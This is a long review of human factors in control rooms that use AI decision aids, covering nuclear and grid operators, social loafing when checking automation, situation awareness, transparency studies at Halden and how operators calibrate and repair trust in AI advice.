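Team orientation has no clear equivalent in software, and people show less of it towards machines. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial and feel less guilt about exploiting it. This has advantages, since operators can ask an AI to check the same number repeatedly without offending it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people may delegate to AI more readily because doing so has fewer social consequences. In a control room, they might also delegate checks they should make themselves.

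### One exchange with a colleague and with an aid

Suppose a reactor has lost its main feedwater and the auxiliary pump has also stopped. The flow meter on the auxiliary line is stuck, so it still shows normal flow.

In a crew without an aid, the unit supervisor reads out the step for checking auxiliary feedwater flow. The balance-of-plant operator reports a normal value, and the supervisor repeats it. The procedure requires nothing more, but the operator notices on the same panel that the steam generator levels are still falling and tells the supervisor that this is inconsistent with normal flow. The supervisor stops reading and sends a field operator to the pump. When the field operator calls back, the balance-of-plant operator is busy with several alarms, so the reactor operator answers. The field operator reports that the pump has stopped, and the supervisor turns to the procedure for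 a total loss of feedwater, which leads to feed and bleed.

Now suppose an AI aid works through the procedure with the supervisor. Within a second, it retrieves the flow reading, finds it above the limit, marks the step as complete and displays the next one, without anyone having looked at the panel. The balance-of-plant operator may still notice the levels, but no longer has a reason to look at that moment.

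Whether the aid catches the contradiction depends on its design. If engineers programmed it to compare flow with level, it could raise the alarm sooner than a person would. Without that programming, a language model with access to the plant data might still find the mismatch, but perhaps only when somebody asks whether the readings fit together, and a person who thinks to ask that has already done much of the diagnosis. Even after a correct warning, someone has to read it, believe it, send the field operator and answer the telephone.

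Human crews can miss such things too. At Three Mile Island, closed valves kept auxiliary feedwater out of the steam generators for about eight minutes before an operator noticed. The aid's version of the exchange depends more on what the designers foresaw, but it is not always worse.

Something similar happened to real crews when a utility computerised its emergency procedures. Joe and colleagues describe the case, which Roth and O'Hara studied in a training simulator. The system retrieved data, checked its quality, worked out the logic of each step and kept track of the crew's place. This reduced the work enough for one person to manage the procedure alone. The operators at the panels had little to do except carry out an occasional action for the supervisor. They felt out of the loop, lost track of the procedure and were unsure what to do. Neither the designers nor the plant's staff had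 expected this.

The effect of automation on teamwork depends not only on the level of automation but also on whose work the machine takes over and what that person does instead. In an experiment by Wright and Kaber, also in the review, two-person crews defended a base against a simulated attack. The results suggested that automating the early and intermediate stages of a task, such as gathering and analysing information, can benefit teamwork. Automating the choice of action helped only in some contexts. Yet the computerised procedures isolated the panel operators even though they automated mainly the early stages.

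### Seven principles from human teams

Joe and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, presented their review at PSAM 12, a 2014 conference on probabilistic safety assessment. They noticed that engineers who tried to make automation a "team player" usually relied on a simplified idea of human teams. They therefore derived seven principles from research on human teams and compared each with the known limitations of automation, without running an experiment.

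| Principle of human teams | Limitation of automation |
|---|---|
| Belief in the team | Appeals to team spirit have no effect; automation has no sense of responsibility |
| Effective communication | Exchanges are constrained and often clumsy |
| Leadership | Automation is indifferent to how well people lead, and would be unlikely to inspire them if it led |
| Monitoring and feedback | People and automation have trouble anticipating each other's intentions |
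| Coordination and assistance | Automation is poor at recognising when a person needs help and at adapting to new situations |
| Awareness of what affects performance | Automation does not feel anxiety or time pressure as people do; dealing with it can add to their workload |
| Awareness that each person understands the situation differently | People and automation have difficulty reaching a shared understanding |

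Joe and colleagues conclude that the principles "do not translate well" to teams that include automation. This follows partly from the approach, since any machine will fall short of a standard drawn from human teams. Some of the differences are advantages. They acknowledge that many problems in human teams come from emotion, low morale and poor memory, which automation need not share. A crew under time pressure may benefit from an aid that isn't affected by it.

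The row on communication is the most outdated. In 2014, operators had to fit their questions to the formats that programmers had provided, but they can now ask a language model in ordinary words. The row on belief in the team is the least outdated, since even Lou and colleagues, who want AI to become a full team member, accept that it cannot take full responsibility for a decision.

Where a machine cannot do what a human teammate does, Joe and colleagues want designers to find another way to get the same result. For example, an aid that cannot tell when an operator is busy could hold back minor messages during an emergency.

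### TenneT's grid control room

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its control room operators, like those in a nuclear plant, work in crews with alarms and procedures, and a mistake can contribute to a blackout. Some operators use GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in any grid control room.

GridOptions deals with congestion, which occurs when the power on a line nears or exceeds the safe limit. Operators can often relieve the line by changing how circuits connect inside substations. This is cheaper than paying a power producer to cut output, but there are too many combinations to work through by hand.

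*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version of the program that covers nine substations. The program calculates the power flows for each permitted arrangement throughout the next day, both with all equipment working and with any one component out of service. It keeps the arrangements that stay within the limits and searches for daily schedules that balance low line loads against little switching. It then selects 20 to 30 varied strategies from these schedules. Relatively simple strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. The program does all this by search and optimisation, and the developers mention machine learning only as a way to make later versions faster.

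In the first deployment, operators got a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of new ones every day, because the full calculation took too long and operators must understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before applying it. The developers planned to update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. They gave up some of the tool's ability to adapt so that operators would understand its proposals.

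*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. They worked through 11 subtasks. Four of the operators needed some help, but nobody failed. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100. Three of them also did freer tasks and then rated usability at 92 out of 100 and workload at zero. The evaluation included no poor suggestions, so it did not test whether the operators would catch one.

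Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, also describe the tool's assistance as one-way, because operators cannot respond to its recommendations to refine them. They propose designs, which are not working systems, for a more conversational version. An operator could, for instance, ask for a solution in a particular region within five minutes. For the next day's planning, the operator and the AI would compare several weather forecasts and look for a plan that works in more than one.

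Koster's earlier observations, which covered eight operators over two half-shifts, show how much operators still had to do themselves with the existing tools. In one incident, the load on part of the grid rose to 110% although the forecast had shown no problem. When it reached 120%, the operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was good enough. Paying producers to cut output would have taken too long. The operator isolated a section of the grid, which ended the overload but left the system without its usual protection against another failure. A regional colleague arranged the switching. The operator then got two producers to reduce their output as a lasting solution and looked for the cause, which was a facility producing 70 megawatts after declaring an output of zero.

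GridOptions would probably not have suggested isolating the section, because its first version excludes any arrangement in which a single failure could cut off part of the grid. That rule makes sense for planning a day ahead, but the operator had a reason to accept the risk for a short time.

The tools also failed to flag that the forecast for the facility differed from the live measurement, so the operator had to find the discrepancy by comparing screens. Software is well suited to making such comparisons, and Koster suggests that AI could do so continuously. This monitoring would not require it to guess anyone's intentions.

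The Swiss grid company has gone further than TenneT. According to Swissgrid (2026), its AI tool decides how much control energy (the reserve that balances supply and demand) the grid needs and activates it automatically. The operators keep an overview and make regular checks, so their main remaining job in this task is to monitor the tool.

### Checking a machine's work

People often put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

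Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether the same would happen with a robot. They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry except inside a small window that the students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where the students looked. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects. The robot only pretended to inspect the boards, and the researchers controlled the marks.

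The robot marked the first 240 pictures correctly but missed five defects in the last 80. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, compared with 3.3 for students who worked with the robot. Yet both groups searched almost the whole of each board, took about the same time and said that they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If operators do the same, a supervisor cannot tell how carefully they have checked a panel from the time they spend at it.

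The evidence for this is fairly weak. The reported p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the robot made no difference, is 0.029. It seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment also had no group with a human partner, so it cannot show whether people check a robot's work less carefully than a colleague's.

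The result could also reflect people's tendency to overlook things they rarely find, even when they are trying hard. Students who worked alone had been finding defects themselves from the start, while those with the robot had seen 240 pictures without an unmarked defect. A control-room operator who checks a reliable aid would be in the same position, so the result may still be relevant even if social loafing did not cause it.

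There appears to be no direct replication so far. *Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of related experiments in which AI's effect on social loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. People may also do too much when they work with an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), participants made more control actions in teams with an AI than in all-human teams, and the mixed teams performed worse. The researchers think participants were trying to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings.

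A partner's reliability may explain part of the difference. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of pairs of human inspectors, cites earlier research in which people did not loaf when their partner was moderately reliable and sometimes worked harder when their partner was poor. If the same is true of machines, operators will check an aid least carefully when it is nearly always right.

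### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a teammate. In the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a committee advising the Air Force saw "significant value in considering the human and AI as a team". It argued that this leads designers to think about how the roles fit together and how the members communicate. It still thought people should generally have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons. It also expected the team to outperform people or AI alone only if people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time.

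In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein and colleagues set out what a machine would need to do to be a team player, including commit to the team's goals, behave predictably, accept direction, and make its status and intentions clear. According to *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 papers, they imagined that future agents would resemble novice workers. GridOptions meets only some of these requirements. Its fixed shortlist makes it predictable, but operators cannot redirect its search.

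Others consider the word misleading. After the circuit-board experiment, a critic named Richardson told New Scientist that she rejected the idea that the students and the robot were collaborating. According to SHRM, a human-resources association, she thought workers were letting a tool do whatever they think it can do, as they always have. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers who imitate human teammates may neglect what computers do better than people. Joe and colleagues also object that people can give automation the authority to act but remain responsible for the result.

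Lou and colleagues reply that people who regard AI as a static tool will underuse it. That may be true of office work, but more use is not obviously better in a control room. Richardson's account also does not solve the safety problem, because a missed defect does the same harm whether the inspector was relying on a teammate or a tool. She suggests that a bonus for spotting errors would make people try harder, but it might not help much if the students were already trying hard, as they said, and had stopped expecting to find errors.

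Calling an aid a "teammate" or a "tool" could mislead an HRA analyst. An analyst who thinks of it as a teammate may credit it with the full value of a second person, although it does only some of that person's jobs. If the analyst thinks of it as a tool, they may leave the analysis of the crew unchanged. With the computerised procedures, that analyst would have counted the supervisor's lighter workload but missed that the operators at the panels no longer knew what was going on.

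## Shared situation awareness between operators and an AI

The panel operators who lost track of the computerised procedures had lost situation awareness, although the gauges in front of them still worked. The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels in an influential 1995 theory. At level 1, an operator perceives that the water in a steam generator is falling. At level 2, the operator understands that feedwater is not reaching the generator. At level 3, the operator anticipates that the generator will boil dry in perhaps half an hour.

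A person can get one level of situation awareness right and the next one wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island correctly read a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling circuit. They took it to mean that the whole circuit was full, but the circuit was losing water through the stuck valve at the top of the tank. How operators interpret a reading depends on their mental model, which is their lasting knowledge of how the plant works. They build this model over years of training, while their awareness changes from minute to minute.

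### From one person's awareness to a crew's

Crew members need different but overlapping information about the plant. The reactor operator, for example, needs few of the balance-of-plant operator's details about the turbine, but both need to know how much steam it is drawing, because drawing more steam cools the water that returns to the core, which raises the reactor's power. Shared situation awareness concerns this overlap. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, use a common definition, "a shared understanding of that subset of information" that every member needs. A crew can share an understanding that is wrong, as happened at Three Mile Island.

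The National Academies committee, which Endsley chaired, listed what human teams need to maintain shared situation awareness. Members have to know what information the others need, and they share it through common displays, conversation and working in the same room. They also need shared mental models, which come from common training, so that they draw the same conclusions from that information. When two operators have practised the same accidents, one can say "level's dropping in B" and the other will know which readings to expect next.

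Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a rival theory in 2006, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Each person holds a part of it, and so does a logbook or an alarm screen. The parts need not overlap, but they have to be compatible, and the right one has to reach the right person in time. On this view, an AI aid that works from a very different picture than the operator's is not a problem in itself. Critics answer that equipment only holds data, and nobody is aware of it until a person reads it. At Three Mile Island, lights on the panel showed that the auxiliary feedwater valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one of the lights and the crew at first overlooked both. Other researchers, whom the National Academies also cite, focus more on how a team coordinates to build awareness than on what each member knows.

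Under either theory, an HRA analyst has much the same practical task of determining which facts must reach the person who acts, and by when.

### How researchers measure awareness

In the best-known method for measuring situation awareness, the researcher freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which pumps are running and whether the pressure will rise or fall. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's records. The Halden laboratory developed a version for control rooms that asks how readings have changed and how they are likely to develop. To measure shared awareness, researchers can ask two crew members the same questions and count how often both are right. However, the freeze interrupts the work, and the questions partly test memory, since an operator may know where to find a number without remembering it.

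A second method asks operators questions while they work, with the displays still visible, and times their answers, since someone who understands the situation should know where to look. But a question can draw attention to something the operator had missed. The easiest method is to ask people to rate their own awareness afterwards, though they cannot take into account anything they failed to notice.

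*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 35 participants, most of them students, classified ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect without any AI support. After each scenario, they answered true-or-false questions about it and rated how sure they were. They classified about 81% of the ships correctly but answered only 57–67% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were also somewhat overconfident on average. Classifying a ship only required counting suspicious features, which may explain why participants did it well with little awareness of the wider scene. At least for simple tasks, then, performing well is weak evidence of situation awareness.

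### Why an AI cannot take the same tests

The freeze method works on people because their memory and attention are limited, so what they recall shows roughly what they attended to. A computer aid can store every reading, so it could answer every question correctly even if its diagnosis had used none of them. Timing the answers doesn't solve this, because a program's speed depends on its design and hardware.

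Many diagnostic aids are classifiers, programs that sort plant data into a fixed list of faults, and these cannot answer questions. A language model can, and it will rate its own awareness if asked. But it generates that rating in the same way as any other text, so the rating may not match what determined its diagnosis. The question also becomes part of the model's input and can change its later advice.

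Researchers can rerun an AI on the same moment with one reading changed, which they cannot do with a person. If its diagnosis stays the same when they falsify the radiation reading, the diagnosis did not depend on that reading alone. This tests which information the AI uses, but researchers would still have to ask the operators which information they think it uses and compare their answers with the test results.

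Srivastava and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting how often people agreed with an "AI" that followed a script. They asked 90 people online to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw information about dust storms, satellites and the angle of entry, while others saw only charts of the planned trajectory. Each person decided before learning the AI's recommendation. Agreement was mostly 60–85% among people without the background information, compared with 80–95% among those who had it.

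The researchers call agreement with the AI "a crude measure" of shared awareness. Because the AI was always right, higher agreement may only mean that better-informed people made better decisions. After participants saw the AI's advice, agreement rose to about 90% in every group, but people who had lacked the background information changed their minds more often to reach that level. Anyone who measured only the final agreement would have concluded that all the groups understood the situation equally well.

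### What an operator and an AI can share

The simplest thing to share is access to the same plant data, but even this is difficult. An aid may read thousands of sensors while the operator has only a few of them on screen, and the operator may take a telephone call from a field operator that the aid never hears. The National Academies add that people and AI are likely to interpret the same information through different mental models, which a common data feed cannot fix.

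Designers can go further and show what information the AI has used, as in the screen Cho and Lee (2026) describe in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*. The top of the screen shows the most likely fault and the matching procedure. Operators can select the fault to see the other candidates and a confidence level for each. A plant diagram below uses red, orange and yellow to show which systems contributed most to the diagnosis. Another panel shows whether the plant meets the procedure's entry conditions and warns of instruments that appear faulty. Cho and Lee included these checks partly because diagnostic models are sensitive to faulty instruments and may behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data. They have not yet tested the screen with operators.

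The National Academies distinguish a display of what the AI is doing now from an explanation of why it did something earlier. When time is short, they expect operators to rely mainly on the display. Explanations would mostly improve operators' mental model of the AI for later use, so they might be more useful to a plant in training than during an emergency.

A stated confidence is the third thing to share, and it is easy to misread. A classifier commonly gives each fault on its list a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

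pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If the classifier gives three faults scores of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even when the real fault is not on the list and every listed fault is wrong. An operator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the real fault is missing should therefore read 93.6% as about 84%, even if the classifier is otherwise well calibrated.

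A single percentage also combines several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies distinguish uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next and about whether an action will work. The first three correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An operator would check an instrument if the data were in doubt and prepare a fallback if the action might not work, but can't tell from "84%" which is needed.

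The crew also needs to be aware of the aid itself. Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, apply the three levels of situation awareness to automation: operators perceive its current status, understand what that means for the plant and estimate what it will do next. With an AI aid, this includes knowing where its advice tends to be poor. That knowledge can go out of date when engineers retrain the model, whereas a pump's behavior changes little from year to year.

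An AI teammate may also need an up-to-date model of the tasks, its human teammates and its own limits, according to the National Academies. If a field operator closes a valve by hand and an aid has no record of it, the aid may keep recommending that the crew close the valve. The committee considered it an open research question whether an AI that also tracked the operators' workload or attention would coordinate better with them.

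### Agreeing on a fault for different reasons

Suppose a tube in steam generator A starts to leak, so slightly radioactive water escapes into the steam. A radiation monitor on generator A's steam line sets off an alarm. At the same time, a faulty meter makes the feedwater flow to generator B look too low. Low feedwater flow can also be a sign of a leaking tube, because water from the leak replaces some of the feedwater.

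| | Operator | AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: readings | Radiation is rising in the steam from A | Pressuriser level is falling; feedwater flow to B is low |
| Level 2: meaning | A tube is leaking in A | A tube is leaking, most likely in B |
| Level 3: what comes next | The water level in A will rise | The water level in B will rise |

The top line of the aid's screen reads "steam generator tube leak, 94%". The operator has just told the supervisor that there is a tube leak, so the supervisor has two sources that agree and moves on. But the aid has placed the leak in generator B, and the operator has placed it in A. If the crew follows the aid's valve list for B, they will shut off the intact generator while radioactive steam continues to leave A.

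The crew may well catch this, since they have the radiation alarm, but the earlier agreement has given them a reason not to look again. An analyst who credited the aid as an independent check on the diagnosis would also be counting agreement on only the name of the fault. On a screen like Cho and Lee's, generator B would appear in red, and the faulty meter might appear among the warnings. To benefit from this, the crew would have to study those panels after already reading the answer they expected in the top line.

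### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Human factors specialists often call a system transparent if operators can see what it is doing and why. Engineers in fields such as remote control use the word to mean almost the opposite, a system so unobtrusive that users notice only the task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls the first "seeing into" automation and the second "seeing through" it.

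Keeping automation hidden, so that operators see through it, can be the better choice. Electronic stability control corrects a skidding car without telling the driver how, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing took the same approach with the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Designers had considered a light to warn of its failure but merged it with the indicator for another system, and the company left the software out of the pilots' manual. When the software activated when it shouldn't have, the pilots were fighting a system they had no way to understand. Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that hidden automation is always wrong, but they want designers to test the choice in realistic conditions with people in the loop.

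Operators can see that an aid is giving them advice, but they may not see everything it does. If AI filters the alarms before they reach the crew, the operators see the remaining alarms but not the filtering. If it removes the wrong alarm, they lose level 1 situation awareness without knowing that anything is missing.

Skraaning and colleagues propose "attainable comprehension" for AI that is too complex to understand fully, in which operators get a simplified rationale for its decisions. This risks convincing operators with a rationale that doesn't reflect how the AI reached its diagnosis.

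### The Halden experiments

Halden is one of the few places where researchers can test such ideas on real crews. Its laboratory has three full-scope simulators, which professional crews operate while researchers watch from a gallery, according to IFE, which runs it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested seeing-into transparency with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators.

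The first two experiments dealt with component-level automation, such as controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of equipment on and off in sequence. When the displays showed what this automation was doing, the crews appeared to benefit, as the researchers had expected.

One plausible reason is that automation can hide a fault. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among the ways automation can fail even when all its parts work. For example, if a tank leaks, its controller lets in more water and the level stays normal. An operator who watches only the level won't notice the leak, but a display that shows the controller opening the valve wider and wider reveals it.

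In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays represented it as an agent, but this time the benefits did not appear. The experiment seems to be one from 2009 that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the crew helped when something failed. According to Jamieson's slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, a collection edited by Johnsen (2011), the agent paused when it met a problem and resumed only when an operator pressed "Continue".

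Overall, the crews performed about equally well with and without the agent, but they were worse at detection with it. The displays still increased their trust in the automation. Operators liked the design, but they wanted more control over the agent and found its strategy unclear when it paused. Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment as evidence that showing operators too much of the automation's workings can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

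The reason the third result differed is unclear. The crews had no experience with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The agent's displays may also have been less effective. None of the three experiments tested an AI that diagnoses faults. The two favourable results are less relevant to such an aid than the third, because the aid resembles the agent more than it resembles a valve controller. Its output concerns the whole plant, and the operators have to follow a chain of reasoning.

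Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the 2009 data for times when crews had lost track of what the plant was doing. They identified 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. Two experiments from 2002, which varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out, also did not fit the theory that more automation reduces awareness. These results are hard to reconcile with the case of the isolated panel operators. One possible explanation is that the second 2002 experiment used a little-known measure of awareness, though the researchers replied that the measure had been sensitive enough to detect differences between scenarios.

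### Newer studies of transparency

Much of the later research follows a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for the US military. They recommend showing operators the automation's goal, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome. These parallel Endsley's levels, so operators who see all three should be more aware of the situation. When Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model in 2020, they found little support for that prediction. Three studies had reported no results on awareness, one had found small effects for only some of the predictions, and one had found no effect. The evidence that transparency improved performance and trust was stronger, though inconsistent.

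In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept an automated recommendation about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice more accurately when they could see more of the reasoning behind it, but this greater transparency did not cancel the harm from the shorter deadline. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency improved accuracy. Letting people choose how much information they saw was no better than a fixed setting.

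Displaying confidence has been less successful. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested confidence estimates shown beside an aid's advice on avoiding collisions and found no benefit. A likely difference is that people can check a reason against the evidence, but can use a percentage only to judge how far to believe the aid. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results across the wider literature, where researchers also define transparency differently.

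Accepting the right recommendation within 25 seconds does not show that an operator can understand a plant over several hours. Cho and Lee plan to connect their screen to a plant simulator and measure operators' awareness as well as their speed and accuracy. Researchers at Halden are running experiments on a simulated small modular reactor to find out what helps operators cope when, for instance, the automation masks a process failure or two automatic systems work against each other. The participants work alone, so the experiments can test whether one operator understands what the automation is doing, but not whether a crew shares that understanding.

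## Trust in colleagues and trust in an AI

An operator who understands an aid's diagnosis still has to decide whether to act on it. There is rarely time to check everything, so the decision depends partly on trust. Crew members make the same decision about one another's reports throughout a shift. A supervisor who hears a water level from the balance-of-plant operator doesn't normally walk over to read the gauge. When HRA analysts choose a level of dependence between two people, they are partly judging how readily one will accept what the other reports. To judge this for an aid, they need to know whether people trust machines for the same reasons they trust colleagues, and whether they lose that trust in the same way.

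### What trust is based on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gave the most widely used definition of trust between people, which is a willingness to depend on someone for something important, at the risk of being let down, whether or not one can monitor them. This willingness rests on judgements of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a crew may trust an engineer's calculations but not their handling of an emergency. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good, apart from any gain to oneself. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A serious lack of any one of these can undermine trust. For example, an operator may think a shift manager highly competent but still hesitate to report a slip, for fear of how the manager will use it.

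In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed what was known about trust in machines. They divided the basis of that trust into performance, process and purpose, and matched these to the judgements that Mayer and colleagues had described nine years earlier.

| Judgement about a colleague | Basis of trust in automation | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | Closely. People judge both by results, task by task |
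| Integrity | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Loosely. An algorithm can be consistent, but it has no principles to keep to under pressure |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why designers built the automation, and whether operators use it for that | Loosely. Any good intentions are the designers' |

The last row is the weakest match. Lee and See call loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most fundamental elements of trust between people, but automation has no intentions of its own. Mayer and colleagues' definition requires that the trusted party seem to act with a will. Taken strictly, this excludes a pump controller but might include a language model, since Lee and See expected people to attribute motives to machines that talk.

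Operators may also judge an aid's purpose by how it could affect them. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a review for Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) point out that people may use a chatbot less if they think it threatens their jobs. That worry is sensible, but it is unrelated to whether the chatbot's diagnosis is right.

Predictability affects trust in people and machines differently. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who predictably punishes anyone who brings bad news, which makes nobody more willing to bring it. In a machine, predictability can make a fault tolerable. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered operators' trust more than a large but constant error, and that people rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. An operator can correct for a gauge that always reads 2% high more easily than for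 a language model's less regular errors.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, an action or a quality of the thing trusted. Lee and See use it only for the attitude. Reliance is the action, such as shutting the valve that the aid indicates. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

An operator may trust an aid but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because nothing else has worked. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. According to Lee and See, operators who trust themselves more than the automation tend to take manual control, while those with little confidence in themselves tend to leave the automation running.

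Measuring trustworthiness is difficult too. Yamani and colleagues take six attributes from a benchmark for language models (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics) and suggest that they add up to the characteristics on which trust depends:

s = attribute₁ + attribute₂ + … + attribute₆

They leave the weights for later research. But a sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. Excellent privacy does not help a crew that has received the wrong diagnosis. The older account, in which one serious failing can undermine the rest, seems a better guide for a control room.

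Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Researchers check this behaviourally by comparing people's decisions with the quality of each piece of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that did so. The table below uses the review's definitions, with illustrative numbers for a crew that receives 100 diagnoses from an aid with 94% accuracy and accepts 94% of them at random.

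| | Crew accepts | Crew rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance: 88 | Under-reliance: 6 |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 6 | Appropriate rejection: 0 |

This crew's acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy exactly, yet the crew accepts nearly all the wrong advice and rejects some that is right. Being calibrated on average is not enough, because the crew also has to tell good advice from bad. That requires trust that varies with the function the aid is performing and with the situation, which Lee and See call specificity. A crew might learn that an aid is good at finding leaks but poor at noticing failed instruments. People can learn such limits, at least in simple tasks. In *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, participants who saw the information behind an AI's recommendations could identify when not to rely on them.

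In the table, every accepted wrong answer counts as over-reliance, even if following the aid was sensible overall. The count is still useful to an HRA analyst, because the error affects the plant whether or not the operator was to blame.

Another limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices. In 20 of the 22, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice, which lets researchers see whether it changed their minds. In a control room, however, an aid may well display its diagnosis before the operator has formed one.

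### Starting expectations and first errors

Trust in a colleague usually grows with acquaintance. Mayer and colleagues propose that it depends at first on a person's general readiness to trust and on what others report about the newcomer's integrity, while benevolence becomes important later, as the two get to know each other. Trust in a machine can develop in the opposite order. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith in the automation and only later judged whether it was dependable and predictable. Lee and See think the order depends on the information available rather than on any fixed difference between people and machines. A new aid and a stranger who joins a temporary team both have a stated purpose but no track record.

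People who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find it isn't, even if it would still help them. Lee and See also cite evidence that people are more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though people say they prefer the automated one.

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) makes the most direct comparison in process control. In two experiments, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator. The same program controlled the pump in both cases, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about their partner.

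Trust dropped quickly when the partner's performance declined, whether participants thought the partner was a person or a machine. Trust was related to handing over control in the same way in both cases, but less strongly when they thought the partner was a person. Participants who believed they seemed untrustworthy to a supposedly human partner were more likely to hand over the pump. This belief made no difference with the machine, presumably because participants did not worry about a machine's opinion of them.

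### Repair after an error

Lee and See distinguish a passing fault, such as a failed part that somebody replaces, from a lasting one, such as a software bug. After a passing fault, trust falls and then recovers. With a lasting one, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Lee and Moray found that the effect of a fault on trust fades roughly exponentially:

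remaining loss of trust = initial loss × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the fault, and τ is a constant that sets how slowly trust adjusts. If τ were five shifts, for example, 37% of the loss would remain after five shifts and 14% after ten. Their time-series model accounted for 60–86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

Trust does not always recover fully, possibly because operators who switch a controller off can no longer see whether it has improved. An aid that only advises has an advantage because a sceptical crew can ignore its diagnoses and still check later whether they were right.

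Trust is particularly hard to build when an aid performs badly at first. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of automated recommendations, whose reliability changed over 300 trials. When the recommendations started at 50% reliability, trust fell even though they improved. In a second experiment, a group whose recommendations started at 70% reliability came to trust the system more. These results are a reason not to let crews try an aid that engineers are still debugging, although identifying colours is very different from running a reactor.

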